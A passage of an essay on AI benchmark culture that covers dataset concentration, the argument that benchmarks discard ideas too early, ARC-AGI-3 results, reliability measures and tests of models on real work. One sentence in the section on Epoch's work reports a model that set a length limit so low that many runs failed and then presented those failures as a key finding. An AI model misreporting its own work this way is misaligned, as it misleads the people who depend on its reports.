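Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) is a history of AI research based on 45 interviews, archives and data on 90,000 papers. It distinguishes two ways for a science to judge its work. In organic evaluation, researchers read, criticise and cite one another over years, and weigh several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few measures and applies them to everyone, as in a clinical trial. Most sciences use both, but AI research came to rely mainly on formal evaluation.

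Organic evaluation had worked badly in AI because researchers did not agree on what they were trying to build. John McCarthy thought intelligence rested on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected it to emerge from many limited modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on brain cells. Each camp judged theories by its own standards. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's programme managers in the 1980s often could not assess the work they funded, so they watched speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness.

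In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from new recordings would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, BBN's model beat the rule-based system decisively.

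The share of correct words was a crude measure because it didn't account for meaning and weighted every word equally. But researchers could use it to decide between the two approaches, which years of debate had not settled. They could now make progress on speech or translation without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

Scores also made papers easier to review, because a reviewer can check a table of results quickly, while reviewers may well disagree about whether an idea is deep. Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark result gradually became a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences. Trosten, a researcher at the Norwegian university UiT, describes the kind of paper that resulted, which presents a new deep-learning method, tests it on a few well-known public datasets and reports that it beats everything published before.

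### Research as a sport

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, compare benchmarks to basketball courts. Because every professional court has the same lines, a win in Toronto is comparable to a win in New Orleans. Shared datasets made results in pattern recognition comparable in the 1960s, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. One method for reading handwriting had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests but scored 19.6% on the shared data. Highleyman warned that the dataset was an "unintended, incomplete" standard, but other researchers adopted it because it was available.

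The Netflix Prize shows how much effort a scoreboard can attract. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winning team reached the target in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it. The company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running such a complicated system. Netflix's needs had also changed during the contest, while the target stayed the same. After launching a streaming service in 2007, the company could see what people watched and had less need to predict how many stars they would give a film.

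### Why a leading method is hard to overtake

Once a method leads on an important benchmark, researchers and companies begin to favour it. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had almost the same design as a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size, about 60 million parameters against 10,000. Its makers could train such a large network because they used graphics chips developed for video games. The result persuaded researchers that bigger networks and more data would raise scores. Google and Facebook, which had plenty of data and computers, set up laboratories and hired leading academics to run them.

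Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, explain this with the economics of increasing returns. Each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, because tools, skills and equipment accumulate around it. An early advantage can therefore become permanent even if the technology is not the best one. Their examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor, which became established through early military demand although it was less suitable than the alternatives for civilian power. In AI, neural networks gained part of their early advantage by luck, because graphics chips designed for other purposes happened to suit them.

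Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that a rival method has to introduce a new idea and also match the scores of a method with years of tuning behind it. Suppose the established method scores 80, and 12 of those points come from a decade of better settings, training recipes and software. A new method scores 74 with hardly any tuning. With the same amount of work it might reach 86 or stay at 74, but a reviewer sees only that it is six points behind.

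According to Koch and Peterson, the safest way to build a career is to start from the current leading model and improve it slightly. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Some of the improvements are not real. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) notes that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the gains papers report.

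Other ways of judging a method also became less common. Machine-learning papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Tables showing accuracy alone have largely replaced it. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting a method for lack of a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you had dropped them somewhere else. This is a good defence of deep learning, but the same criticism applies to benchmark research, since people work on problems where they can measure progress.

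### What researchers have measured

The most direct measurement concerns the datasets themselves. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that recorded which datasets each paper used. For their main analysis they took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and 2,063 datasets. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With their correction for small samples, it is

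$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

where $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this value if papers used one of them 70 times and the other three 10 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, that is about the same as the leading dataset's share of uses growing from 61.5% to 70%, a noticeable but not dramatic change for five years.

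Researchers also borrowed many of their datasets from other tasks, although this varied a great deal between fields.

| Type of task | Papers using a borrowed dataset (median task) | Datasets made for the task itself (median task) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In most tasks, researchers created more datasets than they borrowed but used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their methods on data designed for that purpose. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need common data to compare results and only a few organisations can collect certain kinds of data, such as logs from self-driving cars.

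Klinger and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the themes of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, then measured how varied the themes were. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from private companies were less diverse than academic papers and more influential. The companies specialised in deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other methods, on ethics and on uses in health. Stagnation means only that diversity stopped growing, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence that AI research has narrowed.

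For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality presented as desirable, to find out what authors think their readers value.

| What the paper does | Share of 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
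| Values generalisation to new data | 89% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Connects the project to a need in society | 15% |
| Discusses possible harm | 1% |

Pairs of annotators gave the same answer about a sentence 87% of the time, but they agreed only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed. The sample consists of papers that had already succeeded, so it shows which arguments successful authors relied on, but not whether papers with other priorities failed because of those priorities. Most of the papers also appealed to efficiency and novelty, which complicates the claim that only accuracy counts.

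All three studies describe the field before ChatGPT. More recent work suggests that companies' marketing may now partly shape what researchers work on, through the benchmarks they follow. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines benchmarks that people highlight as signs of progress towards human-level AI. Many are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning, but most of these test science and technical subjects, especially mathematics. The study argues that the benchmarks serve more as flexible stories for positioning a product in the market than as standard measures.

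Other recent studies look beyond AI research. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that work using deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, in all four broad domains it covers. Linear and logistic regression, which scientists often use to explain outcomes, have stagnated or fallen behind. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which AI tools raised individual scientists' output but narrowed the range of topics they studied collectively. These findings are about scientists using AI, so they are weak evidence about how benchmarks affect AI research.

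### Other causes in the same years

None of this isolates the effect of benchmarks, because too much else changed at the same time. Training a competitive model became far more expensive. According to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. Researchers moved to industry, where there was more money. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited academics were the most likely to leave, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Many researchers may also have turned to deep learning simply because it worked.

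Two findings do not fit a simple account in which benchmarks narrow research. Language processing was one of the first fields to adopt benchmarks, but Koch and colleagues found the weakest trend towards concentration there, and in some versions of their analysis the direction of the trend was different. After 2013, methods that rival deep learning, such as decision trees and Bayesian networks, received a smaller share of attention because deep learning grew enormously, but the number of papers on them stayed roughly level.

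A stronger test would compare similar research areas that adopted a shared benchmark at different times and check whether each one narrowed after adopting its benchmark. Benchmarks plausibly amplified a change that cheap graphics chips and corporate money also helped start, but without such a comparison nobody can say by how much.

### The argument about lost ideas

Benchmarks may steer research well, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they also have a drawback that is easy to miss. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolves for one purpose and later becomes vital for another. Small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for example, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find a second use, but only if they survive until then. The geometry that Bernhard Riemann developed in 1854 had no physical use until Einstein needed it for general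 relativity about sixty years later.

Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Benchmark results govern careers and funding in AI.
2. Ideas that score badly at first therefore lose support.
3. Some of these ideas later prove necessary.
4. Nobody can pick them out in advance.
5. So a field that relies on one selection rule pays a hidden cost, in useful ideas that it drops too early.

The first premise is true if "govern" means "strongly influence". The interviews and the typical form of a deep-learning paper support that. But reviewers sometimes accept work without a winning score. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be "quite strong enough", but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the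 most cited papers in machine learning.

That reviewer's doubts are also evidence for the fourth premise, which is the best supported. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train almost all neural networks, is another example. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, a topic that nobody looking for a way to train neural networks would have thought to fund. Paul Werbos applied backpropagation to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, and it became popular in machine learning only in 1986.

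Good examples also support the third premise, but they are all ideas that eventually succeeded, so they show that neglected ideas can become important, not how often this happens. The second premise is harder to judge, because an idea with low scores may lose support for several reasons. The two cases that Lotfi and colleagues describe at greatest length are a good test of it.

### Memory networks and machine translation

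Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. This neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and learns which information to keep. Few people cited it in the following decade, when many researchers preferred support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting items into classes. LSTMs later powered voice assistants and helped sustain the research that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

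Neural networks were a good idea that had to wait, but benchmarks were only part of the reason. Koch and Peterson explain that neural networks were hard to train around 2000. Training was slow on the computers available and did not guarantee a good solution, so researchers often needed several attempts and a lot of tuning. Support vector machines, the rival method, did well on benchmarks but also came with mathematical guarantees that theorists liked.

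Neural machine translation had a similar wait. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described an early version in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural ones became competitive in 2014. By then the statistical systems had years of tuning and specialised software behind them, so this case fits the mechanism better than the LSTM does. Still, much of the seventeen-year delay was due to hardware, since researchers did not show until 2007 that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. More support might have led someone to try those chips sooner, but it could not have produced them in 1997. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually confirmed its value, but that they can delay a new approach until it can outperform established ones immediately.

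Benchmarks have also helped unpopular ideas gain acceptance. Theorists looked down on hidden Markov models until one won DARPA's contest. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" before ImageNet, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks. Without a shared test, senior researchers' opinions count for more, and in both cases those researchers had been wrong. The second premise is therefore only partly right. Benchmarks put ideas that need years of development at a disadvantage, but they help ideas that already work and that influential people dislike.

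Lotfi and colleagues also cite the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh how relevant each word in a sentence is to the others. It came out of translation research in 2014 and became central to the transformer. AlphaFold2 then adapted the same kind of design to predict the shapes of proteins. They credit this to a separate community of language researchers with its own standards. But that community had been running benchmark contests since the 1980s, so the case is good evidence that a field benefits when people work on different problems, but much weaker evidence that it benefits from fewer benchmarks.

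### Whether the cost is worth worrying about

One objection to this argument is that AI has made extraordinary progress under this system. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they give large companies a structural advantage, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. Lotfi and colleagues do not dispute this success, but they reply that benchmarks only selected deep learning, which was available because a small group of researchers had kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had lost interest. Their warning is mainly about alignment and safety research, where they think nobody has yet defined success.

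Besides selecting, benchmarks may have sped up research. The statistician David Donoho argues, as Lotfi and colleagues summarise it, that science speeds up when researchers share their data and code and compete on common challenges. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility". Anyone can rerun a rival's method, compare it directly and build on it the same day. Under the old arrangement, other teams might have spent years building on the handwriting program whose result fell from 78.4% to 19.6%.

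In response to Donoho, Recht accepts that machine learning advances quickly but compares it to a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. The two positions are compatible. Sharing data and code helps almost any kind of research, including the kind that Lotfi and colleagues want to protect. The problem they describe comes from using a single score to decide what is worth publishing, and a field could stop doing that and still share data and code.

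A more difficult objection is that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, so the hidden harm may be impossible to test for. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot name a lost idea, and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because an extinct species is gone, whereas the LSTM paper was still available when faster computers arrived. A field can still lose the people who know how to make an idea work, and the ideas that nobody had time to write down. In the known cases the harm was a delay, which may still have been serious.

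Uncertainty alone does not tell us how much support neglected ideas should get. Suppose that backing one of them costs $c$, and that it has a chance $p$ of producing something worth $V$. Backing such ideas pays off on average only if

$$pV > c.$$

If a success is worth 100 times the cost and one idea in 50 succeeds, the average return is twice the cost. If only one in 500 succeeds, the return is a fifth of the cost. The third and fourth premises establish that $p$ is above zero and that nobody knows which ideas will succeed, but not how large $p$ is. So the conclusion that something is lost is sound, but the claim that the field now explores too little remains a judgement.

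Lotfi and colleagues defend that judgement by comparing the possible mistakes. Acting on it would waste some effort if they are wrong, but ignoring it could mean discarding what the field most needs if they are right. This argument is persuasive for a modest share of the research budget, but less so as the share grows, because the money would come from work that is also producing useful results.

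Critics may also worry that protecting unproven ideas would shelter bad research. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot tell a neglected breakthrough from work that deserves neglect. They would still require such work to be rigorous, clear or original, and would protect it only for a limited time. These conditions limit the waste, but the protection would not have helped the LSTM much unless it had lasted at least ten years.

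Wealthy company laboratories can afford to ignore leaderboards, which may already have solved part of the problem. Google, for example, introduced the transformer in 2017. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that a few companies would then choose which questions anyone explores, and might neglect those that benefit the public more than the company. The companies may also not be using this freedom. Several researchers at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson in interviews that the largest firms had kept the field focused on making models bigger. Koch and Peterson judge that there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017 and 2021.

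## Intelligence: what a test score leaves out

A high test score could be evidence of at least four different things. The model may be skilled at the tasks on the test, good at learning tasks that are new to it, reliable enough to get the same kind of task right every time, or useful to people in their work. Bigger models have scored higher on almost every kind of test, and many people take the rise as a sign of growing intelligence.

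A system can have some of these qualities without the others. A pocket calculator is skilled and reliable at arithmetic but cannot learn anything. A gifted beginner at chess learns fast but still loses to a cheap chess program. A model that solves 95% of school word problems is more useful to a teacher who checks its answers than to a pupil who cannot check them.

### Skill and the ability to learn

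In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learnt it, and could probably have learnt many other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice.

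Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, which he calls the scope. Efficiency depends on three things. Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest program that did perfectly in practice would also pass the test. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is

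$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right],$$

where $T$ is a task in the scope and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required. The sum covers every course of practice $C$ that brings the system up to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of each. $GD$, $P$ and $E$ are the generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. If everything else is equal, a system that needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience to reach the same level counts as half as intelligent. The weight $\omega_T$ is the value that the tester places on the task, so the definition openly contains a value judgement.

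Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, because Chollet measures priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method exists for finding those lengths. He offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, and does not claim it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. An elderly doctor who is slow to pick up new software may still make brilliant diagnoses, and most people would call that intelligence too.

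### Learning new games

Chollet also introduced a benchmark, ARC, meant to test learning. Its puzzles assume only what he takes to be innate human knowledge about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games first. For each level, it set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

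Models went from failing this test to mastering it within a few months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The models also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain faster learners even after models could finish the games.

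The score depended heavily on the software around the model. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. The Decoder reports Chollet's view that testers should not use software made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and their cost. This seems reasonable, but it means anyone quoting a score has to say which settings produced it.

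These results are strong evidence that current models can learn something new from little experience. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because counting actions measures experience within the game but not prior knowledge. Under his 2019 guidelines, systems with more prior knowledge than such a test assumes should not take it. A language model has read about thousands of games, and its developer may have trained it on similar puzzles. That background would not reveal the rules of an unseen game, but it makes the comparison with members of the public less fair. ARC Prize says the result does not prove human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

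Learning over a longer period may also be a separate ability. In July 2026, before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. The models tried few of the 32 broad types of deck that players can build, and they struggled even with a strategy guide.

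### Right once and right every time

A model that usually gets an easy question right may still get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

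If a model gets $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, it scores 83% on that question, but the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is only a third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the chances for the four questions in a family to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question four times.

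The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which required them to be right every time. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable, because if each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The real models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The strict score therefore combines unpredictable errors with fixed gaps in ability. Users can learn to work around a fixed gap, such as trouble with a certain kind of picture, but they have to check for unpredictable errors.

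In the study, four people tried one question from each family, once, and got 90.8% right. Someone who made random slips at that rate would get all four variants right only about 68% of the time, so the study does not show that people are more reliable than models. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results do not show how often models fail on everyday requests. They do show that a single-try score of 97% is compatible with quite different levels of dependability.

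### Work that someone has to accept

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as demanding what real-world tasks demand, such as planning and coping with ambiguity. Epoch AI has tested models on real work that its own staff do, and the results look different.

In October 2026, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so this figure does not mean that they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that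 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they differ on almost everything discussed so far.

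| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new games (ARC-AGI-3) | 100% | 97.7% |
| Easy questions, one try | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Easy questions, right every time | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Epoch's own work, requirements met | 65% | 82% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on the first three measures and well behind on the last. An employer who chose it for its reliability on easy questions might get worse research reports. Even among benchmarks, an overall score can hide a difference like this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

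Epoch's figures come from a few tasks at one organisation, and they may understate progress. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators remove each task that models master, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay low while models take over more of the work.

A model that cannot do a job alone may still help the person doing it, and measuring that help requires studying people as they work with the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot used only one task. It also had no group without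 AI, so it shows how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6, but not how much AI helped overall.

### Whether any finite test can measure general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that adding more kinds of task to a benchmark cannot make it capture everything. The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an arbitrary assortment, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

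Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Every dataset is finite, and particular people made it in a particular place and time.
2. The makers of "general" benchmarks choose tasks for convenience, without a theory of the ability they want to test.
3. General ability covers an open-ended range of tasks and settings.
4. So no dataset can stand for general ability, and adding more tasks will not help.

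The first two premises have good support. About 45% of the pictures in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The makers of GLUE, a benchmark for "general-purpose" language understanding, began with 30 suggestions from colleagues and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a model's success on the follow-up, SuperGLUE, a milestone "toward general AI".

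But a finite test can support conclusions about a much larger domain. Suppose a dictionary has 60,000 words and someone knows 700 of 1,000 chosen at random. We can infer that this person knows about 42,000 of the 60,000, give or take 1,700. A small sample is enough because it is drawn from a complete list. No such list exists for "language understanding", so the argument depends mostly on its third premise. It applies to tests without a defined domain, but not to every test that relies on a sample. Raji and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope.

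A test that is not a sample can also support a broad claim if a well-supported theory connects it to the ability. The networks that Freiesleben recommends are based on this idea. Raji and colleagues allow for it when they say that tasks on a legitimate test would be chosen systematically or with reference to theories of cognition. No such theory is yet well established for language models, and as we have seen, existing benchmarks do not clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. The conclusion is therefore right about current benchmarks, but the argument does not rule out a valid test of general ability.

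### Proofs of open theorems

Some of the best evidence of what AI can do comes from outside benchmarks. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They also cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

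Such a proof avoids several weaknesses of benchmark scores. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. Checking the proof also does not depend on an answer key, which may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Lean checks the reasoning itself. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is much easier than checking a long proof.

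The proofs therefore establish that AI can contribute to mathematics beyond anything in its training data, and a low benchmark score elsewhere would not change that. A benchmark counts failures as well as successes, but a famous proof may follow thousands of failed attempts that nobody published, so we cannot work out from the proofs how often AI succeeds.

A proof also does not show how much of the work people did, such as choosing a strategy or spotting a promising step. In Chollet's terms, it shows great skill on a problem far from anything the system had practised, but not how efficiently the system acquired that skill. It is also uncertain how far the ability extends to work that no program can check. A model can propose a thousand arguments and discard those that the proof checker Lean rejects, but no comparable program can check a company's plan for a merger.

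### The comparison with IQ tests

People who interpret benchmark scores as measures of intelligence often have IQ tests in mind. An IQ test is short, yet psychologists use it to draw conclusions about abilities it does not test directly. They can do this because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and because psychologists compare each person's score with those of many other people.

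Inferring intelligence from a test score depends on the test-takers having similar backgrounds. Chollet points out that IQ tests assume a lot of prior knowledge without listing it. People who grew up in similar circumstances share much of that knowledge, but a language model has read far more than any person and has never handled an object.

The tasks that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of question and found that models tended to do worst on the kinds people did best on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. The exact figure may not hold for other questions, since the researchers had looked for ones that models would fail. But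 the results show why an examiner cannot assume, as they would with a person, that a model capable of hard deductions can also count objects.

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, so one could calculate something like an IQ for them. That number would summarise how a model compares with other models, but it would not mean what the same number means for a person, because the model might lack the abilities that usually accompany it in people.

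### Giving up the human yardstick

"The next Turing tests", a policy article in *Science*, proposes that evaluators stop treating human likeness as the goal. A machine passes the test Alan Turing described in 1950 if people exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Researchers have largely stopped using this test as a formal benchmark. But according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, a University of Cambridge research centre, the article argues that the same idea still shapes debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence.

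The article, by José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors, suggests three other standpoints. Diversity means asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of ranking all systems on one scale. Partnership means asking whether people who work with a system become more capable, or rely on it too much and lose skills. Systemicity means asking whether a particular use of AI benefits society as a whole in the long term.

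Recent disagreements over AGI support the proposal. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses the term for AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is almost there. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a commentary in *Nature* by four of the university's academics, who believe AGI has already arrived. All of them compare AI with people, but they choose different people and tasks.

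Turing's test is also a flawed measure of intelligence. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, after the researchers gave it a carefully written personality. The judges were responding partly to its manner, which is weak evidence of its abilities.

Turing's approach does not require an agreed definition of intelligence. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) calls this the approach's great strength, because human intelligence is still poorly understood. Chollet thinks it is a weakness, because the test relies on judges who have no clear definition either. The proposal in *Science* to assess what a system is suitable for largely avoids this dispute, but a hospital or school would then have to specify what makes a system suitable.

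Comparisons with people will remain necessary for some purposes. An employer deciding whether to automate a task needs to know whether a model does it as well as the staff, and Epoch set up its study to make that comparison. Human likeness can also be what needs measuring, for instance to find out how easily AI could impersonate people. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests of how well 37 AI systems could imitate humans. These cases limit the proposal but don't refute it, because they don't require treating human likeness as the general measure of progress.

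A more serious objection is that the new questions are much harder to answer. Testing whether a model suits a role is feasible, and METR's pilot shows how one might begin to measure partnership. But loss of skill may take years to appear, and by the time a study that long ended, the developer would have replaced the model. Benefit to society is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

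## Meaning and understanding: whether correct answers are enough

A model could learn quickly, answer reliably and help people at work, and some critics would still say that it does not understand what it writes. They may mean that the model has no connection to the things its words stand for, or that it answers questions about a concept correctly without having a coherent grasp of it. They may also be objecting to the test, because it treats one interpretation of a text as correct when the interpretation depends on who is reading and why. Different evidence bears on each of these complaints, though people often conflate them.

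### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make a well-known case that language models lack a connection to the world. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and in time can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

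The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B often wrote. A accepts this only because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

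The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is the speaker's communicative intent, and to understand an expression is to work out that intent.
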